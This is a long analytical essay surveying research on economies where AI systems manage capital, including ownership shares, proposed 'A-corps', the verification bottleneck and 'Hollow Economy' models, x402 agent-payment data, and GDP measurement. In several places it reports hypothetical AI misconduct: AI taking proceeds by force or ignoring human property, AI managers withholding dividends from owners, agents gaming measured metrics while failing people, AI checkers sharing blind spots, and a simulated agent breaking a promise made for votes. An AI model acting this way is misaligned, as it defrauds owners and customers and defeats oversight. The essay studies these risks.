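Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which AI works for itself but still respects human property. They start from transformative AI, meaning AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. At first, people own the companies that sell its services. Later, the AI manages the proceeds itself. Its human managers might let it do so in the hope of higher profits, or it might take the proceeds by force. It might have legal personhood or authority to sign contracts for its parent company, or it might act through people it controls or break the law.

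Before taxes and transfers, people's income in their framework is

(1 − ζ_K)rK + wH + (1 − ζ_AI)pA

- K is physical capital, including chips and robots, and r is what each unit earns.
- H is human mental work, and w is the wage.
- A is the amount of AI services, and p is their price.
- ζ_K and ζ_AI are the shares of physical capital and of AI services whose earnings don't go to people.

The same symbols can stand for foreign ownership, because people in a country lose the same income whether it goes to foreigners or to an autonomous AI.

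Suppose capital earns 90, AI services earn 8 and human work earns 2. If AIs keep that 8 but own no capital, people still receive 92 of the total 100. If AIs also own half the capital, people receive 47, and if AIs own 90% of it, people receive 11. People's share therefore depends far more on who owns the capital than on whether AIs keep the pay for their own work.

The framework strengthens that conclusion in the long run. AI software is easy to copy, but chips and robots take time and materials to build, so capital's share of income tends to 1 and the shares of AI services and human work both tend to 0. An AI that only kept its own earnings would therefore end up with a tiny part of the economy. The share going to AI services may rise sharply in an early period, but an AI would have to use that income to buy machines to become a large owner.

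Growiec and colleagues expect it to do so, and expect ζ_K to tend to 1 as human work becomes negligible beside the AI's. Their framework doesn't prove this, because it deliberately leaves out most details of markets and preferences, including who saves how much. In their picture, the human economy falls behind because it runs on people's own machines, human thinking and perhaps some simple AI tools. But if the AI economy needs robots, people could rent their robots to it at the market rate and earn the same return the AI earns on its own robots. The human share would then fall only if people saved less or AI found better investments.

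Human property might not stay safe either. Two economies on one planet could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. Growiec and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable AI might then stop respecting people's property.

### How long a 1% stake would take to grow

The effect of saving is easy to calculate. Let AI control 1% of all capital and people the other 99%, with both earning 10% a year. The AI reinvests everything. People spend an amount equal to 4% of their capital each year, so their capital grows by 6%. Each year, the ratio of AI-controlled capital to people's capital is multiplied by 1.10/1.06, which is about 1.038. It starts at 1/99 and has to reach 1, which takes

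ln(99) / ln(1.10/1.06) ≈ 124 years

The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Return on capital | People spend, as a share of their capital | AI's starting share | Years until AI controls half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% | 124 |
| 30% | 10% | 1% | 57 |
| 30% | 4% | 1% | 147 |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 4% | 10% | 59 |
| 10% | 0% | 1% | Never |

A higher return doesn't speed up the change unless people also spend more. With a 30% return and spending still at 4%, AI takes longer to reach half, because people's capital grows by 26% a year and the ratio of AI's capital to theirs rises by only about 3.2%. People would probably spend more if they earned 30%, though, so 57 years may be the more realistic figure.

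The row with 10% spending is a problem for Davidson's proposal because it shows that protecting people's capital isn't enough to protect their share of the total. If people spent all their returns but none of their original capital, their income would stay the same every year, but AI would control half of all capital after 48 years.

His tax would work much better. If governments took half of the AI's 10% return, its capital would grow by 5% a year, more slowly than people's 6%, and its share would shrink from the start. This would hold even if people spent all the revenue. But the tax would be hard to collect, particularly if AI-run companies could move to countries without one.

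Better investing would help the AI. If it earned 12% while people earned 10% and spent 4%, its share of wealth would reach half in about 83 years. Davidson would reply that people could use equally good AI to invest, which is plausible if such systems are widely available and loyal.

In the original example, people's capital would grow about 1,400-fold over the 124 years, so their disempowerment would be relative, not absolute. Returns would probably drop well before then as land, energy and other resources became scarce. If both sides earned less and people cut their spending to match, the change would take longer.

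The most important assumption is that the AI-controlled capital never pays anyone. If the 1% belonged to companies with human shareholders, those shareholders would have to go more than a century without finding a way to collect their money. Records of legal title would show people owning all of the capital throughout, even when AI managers controlled half of it.

### What the law allows

An AI that couldn't own property could still use property owned by a company, which is already a legal person. State laws that deny AI legal personhood therefore don't settle who directs a company's assets. Rules about company management, such as those Missouri and Delaware have been considering, are more relevant. Delaware corporate law already requires directors to be natural persons.

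*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which AI would run and identifiable people would own. Like an ordinary corporation, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

The A-corp is designed mainly to establish which AI did what. An AI agent can copy itself, work in a swarm with other companies' models and then disappear, leaving nobody to hold responsible. Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and only actions carrying that certificate would legally count as the company's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI agents, such as the power to spend up to $500 on data. A court could trace any certified contract to the human owners and could also take damages from the company's own assets.

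Arbel and colleagues want those damages to influence the AI directly. They argue that AI agents need money, energy and especially computing power to achieve almost any goal. A manager that got its A-corp fined would have less to work with, so it would have a reason to obey the law even if it didn't care about the law. It would also have a reason to share power only with AI agents with the same goals. A-corps that managed this badly would waste their resources and fail, and the survivors would tend to pursue their managers' goals consistently.

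That makes an A-corp easier to hold liable, but it could weaken the owners' position. Under the pressures that Arbel and colleagues describe, a manager benefits from protecting the company's resources, and dividends reduce those resources. An AI manager with goals of its own might therefore treat payments to shareholders like fines, as losses to avoid. Owners would be safer if they could withdraw the certificate at any time, or if the law required A-corps to pay out part of their profits. Either rule would give owners control or income without relying on the manager to respect their title.

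A ban on AI ownership would be simpler. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests restricting AI's ownership of assets and participation in markets, and taxing the revenue it generates, but expects these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a restriction costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. A ban would also cover only legal title, so a company with human shareholders and AI managers could comply and still never pay those shareholders a dividend.

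## Whether people can tell if AI output serves them

A shareholder who can change a company's direction still has to know that it needs changing. In the mining-equipment example, the second owner kept every vote but couldn't assess management's four-thousand-page analysis. Buyers face the same difficulty when a product looks like what they wanted but isn't. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, published in February 2026, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu model an economy in which this difficulty grows because the cost of producing work falls much faster than the cost of checking it.

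### Two costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. Having AI do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K_C

K_C is the available computing power, adjusted for the knowledge that AI can draw on. Companies use AI for a task when it costs less than the wage, w. If w is 1 and K_C is 0.5, AI is cheaper for the easier half of tasks. If K_C doubles, AI is cheaper for practically all of them.

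Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here t(i) is how long a mistake takes to show, from milliseconds for a program that won't run to years for a bad investment. S is the checker's experience, which helps them spot trouble sooner. People check a task only if the cost is below B, the most anyone will pay for the check. If the wage is 50, S is 10 and B is 100, checking a task with a delay of 10 costs 50, which is affordable, but checking one with a delay of 40 would cost 200, so nobody does it.

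The paper's formula charges an expert's wage for the whole delay, even though the check itself might take an afternoon, on the reasoning that somebody has to answer for the result until the truth is known. The formula therefore measures the cost of taking responsibility at least as much as the cost of checking.

The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that are both cheap enough to automate and cheap enough to check. If AI is cheaper for eight tasks in ten, and people can afford to check five of those eight, s_v is 0.5. Companies may hand the other three to AI anyway. Suppose a check costs 20 and would prevent expected harm of 100. A company that would pay for only a tenth of that harm, or 10, saves money by skipping the check. According to Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, AI-written code often ships even when nobody can realistically review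 it line by line.

Automation can also make checking more expensive by removing the routine work that teaches people how to check. In the model, experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/d, where T_m is the share of time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the share they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience fades. If T_m is 0.4, T_sim is 0.1 and d is 0.05, experience settles at 10. If AI takes over most routine work and T_m falls to 0.1, experience drops to 4, and the cost of a check rises from 50 to 125.

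One early sign of the first step is a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI, reported by Murray. We won't know for years whether this leaves too few experienced checkers, and simulated practice could make up for some of the lost work. More experience might not make checks cheaper, though. If experts' wages rose with the square of their experience, an expert with twice the experience would charge four times as much. Even if that expert needed only half the time, the check would cost twice as much.

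### The leak

The authors' measure of the damage is

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

- L_a is the amount of work that AI agents do.
- s_v is the share of that work that people can affordably verify. (In this formula it covers only tasks that AI actually does, so it would be 5/8 in the example above.)
- τ is alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning how closely the agents' work matches what people want.
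- X_A is the work that is both unverified and misaligned. The authors call it a "Trojan Horse" externality, because it passes for useful output and much of the cost falls on others.

If τ is 0.9, s_v is 0.6 and L_a is 100, the leak X_A is 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. If agent labor L_a then grows to 1,000 while τ falls to 0.8 and s_v to 0.2, X_A becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 160. Agent labor has grown tenfold, but the leak has grown fortyfold because the misaligned share (1 − τ) and the unverified share (1 − s_v) have each doubled.

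| Agent labor | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 60 | 200 |
| Unverified but aligned | 36 | 640 |
| Unverified and misaligned (X_A) | 4 | 160 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Most of the unverified work in the second case, 640 units, is what people wanted, but the model leaves it out of production because it counts only verified agent labor as productive. This is hard to accept, since an accurate translation is useful whether or not anyone has checked it. If the model also counted aligned work that nobody checks, useful labor would grow from 96 to 840 instead of from 60 to 200.

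The leak then enters the equation for the growth of capital:

Change in K_G = Y − C_Y − X_A − δK_G

Suppose output (Y) is 300, people consume 200 (C_Y), and capital (K_G), which wears out at rate δ, loses 40 to wear. With a leak of 4, capital grows by 56. With a leak of 160, it shrinks by 100, and people would have to halve their consumption to stop the decline. But an economy with ten times as much agent labor would presumably produce more. If output rose to 500, capital would grow by 100 even with the larger leak. As the paper recognises, the danger comes when the leak grows faster than productivity.

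X_A is an amount of labor in the first equation and an amount of output in the second, so the model tacitly assumes that each unit of misaligned labor uses up one unit of output. If each unit of labor used up a tenth of a unit of output instead, the loss in the second case would be 16.

The paper also derives a tipping point, past which an extra agent leaks more than it adds. If one more unit of verified labor produces output v, an extra agent adds s_v × v and leaks (1 − τ)(1 − s_v). When v is 0.5, the agent adds 0.30 and leaks 0.04 in the first case, but adds 0.10 and leaks 0.16 in the second.

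### The Hollow Economy

Catalini and his co-authors call the result of an unchecked leak a "Hollow Economy." Nominal output is high and the usual statistics may look healthy, but people get less and less real benefit because agents do well on what companies measure and fail at what people wanted. Their examples include a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers, and an investment fund that earns steady returns by taking risks that show up only in a crash. The resources have already been used by the time anyone discovers the failure.

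Human customers stay in this economy, unlike in Alexander's story. Parents keep paying for the tutoring program, and their money still affects what companies make, but it rewards companies for appearing to teach. The parents still cast the votes that McAllester describes, but they base them on false information.

*Post-AGI Economies*, a 2026 paper on autonomy and welfare economics, compares the difficulty of judging whether AI output serves people to the economist George Akerlof's problem of hidden quality, in which genuine and fake goods sell at the same price because buyers can't tell them apart. Suppose a genuine course is worth 100 to a student and costs 70 to provide, while a fake is worth nothing and costs 5. If half of all courses are fake, a student who knows this will pay at most 50, so the genuine providers will close. Once students realise that only fakes remain, they will stop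 buying. The market can therefore keep growing only while buyers underestimate the share of fakes, which is easiest where mistakes take years to show.

### Waste or welfare

Whether the leak is a loss depends, in the model, on a parameter called λ, which runs from 0 to 1. Total welfare is

W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt

U is people's welfare from what they consume, V is AI's welfare from the resources it takes, and r is the rate at which the formula discounts the future. At λ = 0, which the paper calls the parasite view, AI is a tool and the leak is pure waste. At λ = 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and the leak is their consumption. Under the successor view, human consumption could fall to zero without lowering total welfare if AI gained enough.

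Suppose one policy gives people welfare of 100 and AI 10, and another gives people 60 and AI 90. Let λ be the weight given to AI welfare relative to human welfare. The first policy is better at λ = 0, by 100 to 60, the second is better at λ = 1, by 150 to 110, and the two tie at λ = 0.5. No economic data could settle which policy is better, because λ is a moral judgment about whose welfare counts.

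X_A is a poor measure of AI welfare, even for someone who thinks AI welfare matters. It includes faulty code and hidden trading losses, which probably benefit no AI. It also excludes any AI that does good, verified work, so at λ = 1 the formula gives weight to AI systems only when they misbehave unobserved.

### How much the model can support

Catalini, Hui and Wu don't estimate τ, s_v or the other parameters, so their equations show what could make the leak grow, but not how large it is or whether it is growing now. In June 2026, MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* still described the study as a working paper.

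Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, found the paper full of fun ideas but asked whether it was "theory slop". Parts of the economic theory read to him like AI-generated text that was there more for show than to support the argument, though he added that there was no real way to know. Whether or not AI wrote them, the equations contain errors. Besides the mismatch of units, the formula for the tipping point omits a factor for capital's role in production that follows from the paper's own production function, so it overstates what an extra agent adds.

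The bottleneck also comes partly from the paper's definitions. A check counts as execution once a machine can do it, so human verification is bound to be scarce because the term covers only what machines can't yet check.

The basic idea holds up better in the narrower model of peer review in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026), where researchers know the quality of their own work and the editor doesn't. The editor uses a paper's scope as a clue to its quality, because ambitious work is hard for weak researchers to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, scope becomes a less reliable clue. Beyond some point, reviewers establish no more knowledge than before and possibly less, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions, and they may respond by spending less time on reviews. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would never reduce verified knowledge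 and could increase it. The problem in this model therefore comes from the editor's loss of information, and more papers alone wouldn't cause it.

Welfare could still rise in Achim's model, since research costs less to produce. Reviewers in the data he cites were also still agreeing to about as many reviews as before. The share of invitations they accepted on one large submission system fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024, but the number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period.

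People don't have to check everything, either. Catalini and his co-authors treat each task as either feasible to check or not, whereas *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) lets a worker choose how thoroughly to check, with more thorough checks taking more effort. Checking a random sample can save a lot of effort and still catch widespread shoddy work, but it is likely to miss a rare fault, even a disastrous one. If 100 parts in a batch of 1,000 are faulty, testing 50 at random will miss all the faulty ones less than 1% of the time. If only one part is faulty, the same test will miss it 95% of the time.

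### AI checking AI

Companies could also have AI do the checking. The paper predicts that this will backfire, because a checker with the same design and training as the agent will tend to make the same mistakes. In the model, alignment settles at T/(T + D), where T is the time people spend on oversight and D is the pressure on AI to drift from what people want. If T is 0.2 and D is 0.05, alignment is 0.8. When AI checkers replace human ones, the model multiplies D by a penalty, which the paper assumes is much greater than 1 but which nobody has measured. In this example, a penalty of 10 would cut alignment to 0.29, while a penalty of 1 would leave it at 0.8.

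A checker that shares the AI's blind spots can be useless, but that alone doesn't make it harmful. Suppose AI gets 10% of jobs wrong. A checker that catches nine in ten of these errors lets 1% of jobs through with a mistake. One with exactly the same blind spots as the AI lets through the full 10%, the same as having no check. Things get worse only if the company trusts the result and gives AI more work or dismisses its human checkers. This is the false confidence described in the paper, and it seems plausible for a company under pressure to cut costs.

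AI checkers catch at least some of AI's mistakes. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes using AI to work on a problem in economic theory, where adversarial checking caught three false claims that the system had made. The most polished output was the least verified. This single example can't show how many errors both the system and its checkers missed.

### From proofs to purchases

In mathematics, people can now rely on a proof they will never read. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The original hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the Lean community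 certified the next day that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

The checks covered whether the formal statement matched the informal one, whether the code compiled, whether it proved the formal statement, and whether it exploited a bug in Lean's core. Lean applies fixed rules of logic and isn't an AI model trained on similar data, so there is no reason to expect it to share Claude's blind spots. People still had to judge whether the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is far shorter than the proof. Catalini and his co-authors allow for such cases, and name mathematical proofs as an area where checking an answer is much easier than understanding how AI found it.

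The method is less conclusive outside pure mathematics. *EconCSLib* (2026) extends Lean to research in economics and computation, where someone has to confirm that the formal version matches the paper. Its developers use an AI judge to help with this, which could bring back the shared blind spots. Even a perfect translation covers only the mathematics, so Lean could confirm Kantorovich's theorem but not that prices in a real economy reflect what people want.

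In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls software "special" because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. He expects legal, financial and medical work to become measurable too, but thinks politics and frontier research will remain hard to measure. If he is right, AI should make both production and some checking cheaper, which would ease the bottleneck he describes. But cheaper checking would help people only if the new measurements captured what those people cared about.

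Commerce already has easy checks of its own. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists several, including a cleared payment, a delivered parcel and a manufactured part that meets its specification. AI firms could rely on checks like these for most of their trade with each other, but they show only that the seller supplied what the buyer ordered. In Alexander's loop, the steel could arrive on time, every robot could meet its specification and every payment could clear, even if none of it was useful to a person.

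People can judge many of the final products themselves. They know whether a meal was good, and shareholders know whether they received a dividend. It is much harder to tell whether a drug will cause harm in ten years, or whether the company could have paid twice the dividend. For products like the drug, Catalini expects companies to compete by guaranteeing results and paying when AI fails. Such a guarantee could protect people who can't check the work, provided the company still has the money when the harm appears.

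## How much exchange between AIs there is now

Cleared payments are the best public record of how much AI agents buy, though they reveal little about whether the trade serves people. Most of that record comes from x402, a protocol for automatic online payments that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a web server, such as live data or an answer from an AI model, and the server replies with a price. The program signs an authorization to pay and repeats its request. A go-between called a facilitator checks the authorization, records the payment on a blockchain (a public ledger) and pays the network's fee. No person has to approve the purchase. Nearly all the money is USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

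### Two counts of the same payments

In its October report, *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted 138.5 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a network that started at Coinbase (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). The count in mid-2025 was about 1,500. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

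In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) of TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis firm, found 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. They totaled about $52.7 million, an average of roughly 26 cents, and most of that money didn't come from AI agents. By comparison, Citadel Securities puts AI-related capital spending at about $650 billion.

Both firms sell blockchain analysis, so both could gain if companies decide that agents' payments need monitoring. But TRM's main finding makes the market look smaller than headlines suggest, which is some reason to trust that finding.

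### Telling an agent from a script

Chainalysis counts every payment made through the x402 protocol. The firm focused on x402 because Coinbase built it for trade between agents, so it treats use of the protocol as the evidence that an agent was paying. *Agentic payments*, a dataset from Dune, a company that sells blockchain data, also labels payments by protocol. It then classes them, with "high" confidence, as commerce between businesses.

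The x402 protocol doesn't require an agent. A short script that buys the same exchange rate every minute will make 1,440 payments a day without any AI. The ledger would look the same if an agent had decided on each purchase.

Hodge therefore looks at how payers behave. He first removes wallets that pay themselves, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. About half the money goes, leaving $25.6 million. He then applies two tests:

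- **Looser test.** A facilitator sent the payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied.
- **Stricter test.** The payer also kept this up for months, and either joined a public register of agents or paid more than one seller.

Payers that pass the stricter test account for 0.6% of the $25.6 million, or about $150,000, and those that pass the looser one account for 7.5%, or about $1.9 million. Hodge also puts agents' spending in 2026 at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the lower figure much better.

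These tests can be wrong in both directions. An agent that buys all day from one data service at a fixed price fails both, as Hodge acknowledges, and so does one whose purchases average two dollars. A script written to vary its payments could pass. The true share might therefore lie outside the range, but it would have to be many times higher for agents to account for most of the money.

For *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted every USDC payment in August that used the kind of signed authorization x402 uses. Most of the $2.6 billion total has nothing to do with agents, because 88% of it went through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Bitquery tells agents' payments from people's mainly by size, reasoning that people move dollars and agents move fractions of a cent.

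Two repeating patterns made up 83% of the tiny payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. On Base, one wallet paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, about three times a second. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Bitquery says agents on the two networks moved a combined total of about $57,000 in August, but the one-cent payments alone add up to $57,000, so its method should give a higher total. Without the two patterns, about 2.2 million payments a month remain among thousands of buyers and sellers, which Bitquery considers the true size of the market.

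These counts include purchases whether or not the seller is an AI. If an agent buys data from a website at a price the site's owner fixed months ago, only the buyer is an AI. AI-to-AI exchange through x402 must be smaller than agents' total spending, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Where the money ends up

A ledger can show whether a payer's money reached anyone else, though not whether the payer is an AI. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026 by tracing who had funded each wallet and grouping wallets that shared a funder.

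Suppose someone puts $50 into each of 100 wallets. The wallets pay it all to a "shop" half a cent at a time, and the shop sends it back to that person. The ledger now contains a million payments worth $5,000 in total, but nobody outside the group has bought or sold anything. Ling and colleagues call payments fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if the money provably never leaves a closed group like this one. If a little of it does leave, they class the payments within the group as internal.

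| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Within a linked group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |
| Total | 136.7 million payments | $44.1 million |

More than half the money was returning to its senders. In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. Such payments cost the sender almost nothing because the facilitator covers the fees.

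The internal payments are harder to judge because a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers might fund them all from one account, and those customers could be using a real service. If all of the internal payments were genuine, trade between independent parties could be worth up to $20.3 million. At the low end, Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 from outside payers to a service listed in the main public catalog of x402 sellers. The first figure is more than a hundred times the second, and the ledger data isn't enough to narrow the gap.

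An estimate that Visa commissioned from the data firm Artemis falls inside that range, though it covers more than one network. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports that x402 had handled about $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments by April 2026, excluding the fake and test payments Artemis could identify. Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but dividing its totals gives about 14 cents.

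The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base by late June, and Bitquery counted another 9.7 million in August. Their total of 146.4 million exceeds the 138.5 million that Chainalysis reported for the end of September, so the three must be counting payments somewhat differently.

The x402 records contain no sign of a production web like Critch and Russell's, in which money should pass along chains of sellers. Ling and colleagues found almost no such chains. Each hub received money from a set of wallets, and hardly any hub used x402 to buy from another seller. Most pairs of the 40 busiest hubs had no payers in common. The payments could still be genuine, since readers paying a newspaper would produce a similar pattern, and a seller could buy its own supplies by bank transfer.

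### Whether it is growing

Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, told Grigera Naón that growth would probably be exponential. His firm found that the median wallet took 73 days to make its first payment in late 2025 and 18 minutes by the third quarter of 2026. Around 90% of active wallets that met its criteria received more money within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. This pattern would appear if developers were giving agents regular work, but also if an operator filled a hundred wallets and started a script.

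Other figures are less encouraging. Ling and colleagues found that active payers on Base fell from 175,234 in October 2025 to 14,581 in January 2026, whereas a growing market would normally gain customers. Over the same period, the average payer went from 23 payments a month to 832. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* puts monthly volume, excluding suspect payments, at about $1.2 million in May 2026, 77% below its November peak of $5.15 million. Figures from the newsletter Cryptopolitan for the week of August 17 add up to about $368,000 on four networks, compared with just over $10 million in the record week of November.

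The November peak is a poor baseline, though. Hodge found that much of the commerce in late 2025 was speculation, including purchases of newly created joke currencies. By the middle of 2026, AI services again made up a larger share of the commerce. If speculators left and customers stayed, the market could have become more useful even while losing most of its volume.

Base may have a small group of serious sellers. Bitquery found that about three-quarters of the roughly 1,300 Base sellers with ten or more payments in July were still trading in August, compared with only 4.6% of those with fewer than ten. The median seller earned just $2.50 in August.

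### What public payments leave out

Hodge lists x402 as one of four new standards for agents' payments, and it is the only one whose full volume is visible on public blockchains. An agent that books a flight for someone will probably pay by card, and Visa says such payments look a lot like ordinary online shopping. At $527 each, 100,000 flights would match the total value of the payments TRM found on x402. Nobody outside the card networks and the companies running the agents could count those card payments.

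These figures also leave out financial markets, where trading programs have dealt with one another for many years, in far larger sums. The futures sale that preceded the 2010 flash crash was worth $4.1 billion, about 78 times the x402 total. Most such programs follow narrow rules that people wrote, so they wouldn't count as AI agents, but the distinction will become less clear if firms give their trading systems more general instructions.

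The largest gap is probably inside companies, where one department can use another's AI without paying for it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a hundred researchers working 220 days a year would use $52.8 million of AI, about as much as all the x402 payments TRM found in roughly sixteen months, including those from wallets paying themselves. Neither OpenAI nor TRM makes this comparison.

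OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than the list price, and its researchers must be among the heaviest users of AI. More importantly, a researcher chooses each task and decides what to do with the result, so the $2,400 measures how much AI people use, not how much AIs buy from each other.

Still, the comparison shows how much work AIs can exchange without a payment. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a job, and the agent divides it among five others. There would be five sales if those five belonged to outside firms that charged for their help, but none if all six agents ran inside one company. A company could let AI allocate work and computing power across a whole division without changing x402 records.

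### Markets that researchers built

Researchers running an experiment know which traders are agents, which payment records don't show. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded about $4,000 worth of employees' belongings, showing that agents can complete simple trades that people will honor. But Anthropic recruited the people and set their budgets, which capped total spending at $6,900, so the size of this market is not evidence of how much people would let agents spend elsewhere.

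Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* was larger but entirely simulated. In it, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents over purchases such as restaurant meals and home improvements. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to take the first offer they received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

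Microsoft's agents favored speed even when a better offer was coming. That bias matters for Critch and Russell's story because human suppliers could lose business to automated ones without being worse or more expensive. Developers might be able to fix this fairly easily, for instance by making agents collect several offers before choosing.

Both companies gave their agents a market and a reason to use it. *AI Agent Economics*, the August 2026 study of agents under scarcity, tests whether agents would trade without being told to. Each of its 24 main simulations had six identical agents and lasted up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of "energy" and lost 3 a day, plus 0.08 each time it called its AI model. An agent with no energy left dropped out. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units to whoever solved them. Agents could send messages, vote for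 a leader and give each other energy.

In a separate simulation without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. In the 12 simulations of the main comparison, which had puzzles, agents made 86 transfers worth 135 units in total, though two of the simulations had none. Thirty of the transfers went to agents that couldn't otherwise have paid the next daily charge, and kept them going. Agents also made loans, and some promised others access to puzzles in return for votes. One agent won an election this way, but gave the puzzles to three other agents and later admitted breaking its promise.

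Scarcity explained much of this exchange. When agents could continue with no energy, transfers in four simulations fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matching simulations where they needed energy, though they still competed for puzzles. So AI systems can start exchanging things without instructions to trade, at least when they have work to do and something to lose.

The simulated economy was small, however, with about one transfer for every nine days that an agent survived. The researchers had set the number of agents, the prices and the supply of work, so this rate is no guide to trade outside the simulation. The agents also lived mostly on the energy the researchers had given them at the start. In the 12 main simulations they earned 944 units from puzzles, while the daily charge alone came to about 2,400.

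## What national accounts would show and what they would miss

National accounts cover far more of the economy than payment records do, because statisticians also estimate some of what firms make for their own use. But they classify a purchase by what the buyer uses it for, regardless of whether a person or an AI decided to buy it.

In the earlier example, the AI sector's gross output of 1,000 consisted of 750 in inputs, 200 in capital goods and 50 in household purchases, and its GDP was 250. Gross output might triple to 3,000 if the firms split into specialists that bought more inputs from each other, and it would fall to 250 if they all merged. GDP would be 250 in every case, because capital goods count as investment even when a company builds them for itself.

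So GDP could completely miss a boom in AI firms' trade in inputs, but the accounts would show a change in what the sector makes. If households had once bought 200 of the 250 and now bought 50, consumption would have fallen from 80% to 20% of GDP.

### When computing counts as investment

The same hour of computing can count towards GDP or not, depending on who buys it and why. In an example from *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists, OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a new model. That is research, which counts as investment and so adds to GDP. If a carmaker rents the same computers to run its production line, the rental is an input, which isn't counted separately. If statisticians reclassified 100 of the AI sector's 750 in inputs as research, GDP would rise from 250 to 350, even though the computers would be doing the same work.

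The economists also warn that statisticians could make the opposite mistake and understate investment by recording AI servers as inputs. The economists know of no data on how computing services divide between inputs and final purchases. They assume that final users buy a large share, because most ordinary firms have only begun to adopt AI. That share is the most important number here, and their assumption about it is a guess.

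GDP also doesn't subtract the value that capital goods lose through wear and obsolescence. If 120 of the 200 in new capital goods only replaced old ones, the sector's net product would be 130, not 250. This could matter a lot for AI, because better chips quickly make older servers obsolete. A sector that mostly produced replacements for its own machines could keep GDP high while adding little that anyone could consume or build on.

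### Work that disappears from the accounts

GDP can also fall while the same work gets done. *AI Dark Output*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the example of a company that pays an outside provider $10,000 for a human resources service. If an AI provider takes over and still charges $10,000, the accounts record the same output, and only the wages disappear. If the company instead does the job itself with $10 of AI, SemiAnalysis calculates that GDP falls by $9,990.

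That isn't quite right for a company, because the service is an input. Gross output falls by $9,990, but if the company keeps selling its own products at the same prices, its value added rises by the $9,990 it saves, which exactly offsets the net loss among its suppliers. GDP falls only if the company passes the saving on in lower prices, and even then GDP adjusted for inflation should stay the same if statisticians notice the price cut.

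The calculation works for a final buyer. A family that stops paying a lawyer $10,000 and uses $10 of AI instead reduces its consumption by $9,990, at least until it spends the money on something else. The calculation also works for many public services, because statisticians often value them at the cost of providing them, as Coyle and Poquiz (2025) point out in *Making AI Count*. A government office that replaced $10,000 of staff time with $10 of AI would seem to produce $9,990 less, even if its service improved.

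In principle, adjusting for inflation should correct the family's case too, because the price of the service has fallen sharply. But statisticians have no standard unit of legal work, so they mostly divide lawyers' receipts by an index of what lawyers charge. If AI takes over the simple documents, lawyers are left with the expensive ones, and SemiAnalysis expects the index to rise even though the cost of a basic will has fallen from $150 to 50 cents.

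Some of the missing output is work that nobody used to buy. SemiAnalysis imagines the price of a literature review falling from $2,000 to $2, so that a firm orders one before every project. Five hundred reviews would appear in the accounts as at most $1,000 of AI services. Valuing them at the old price would give $1 million, far too much because the firm never thought most of them were worth $2,000. Their true value is somewhere in between and can't be determined from transactions.

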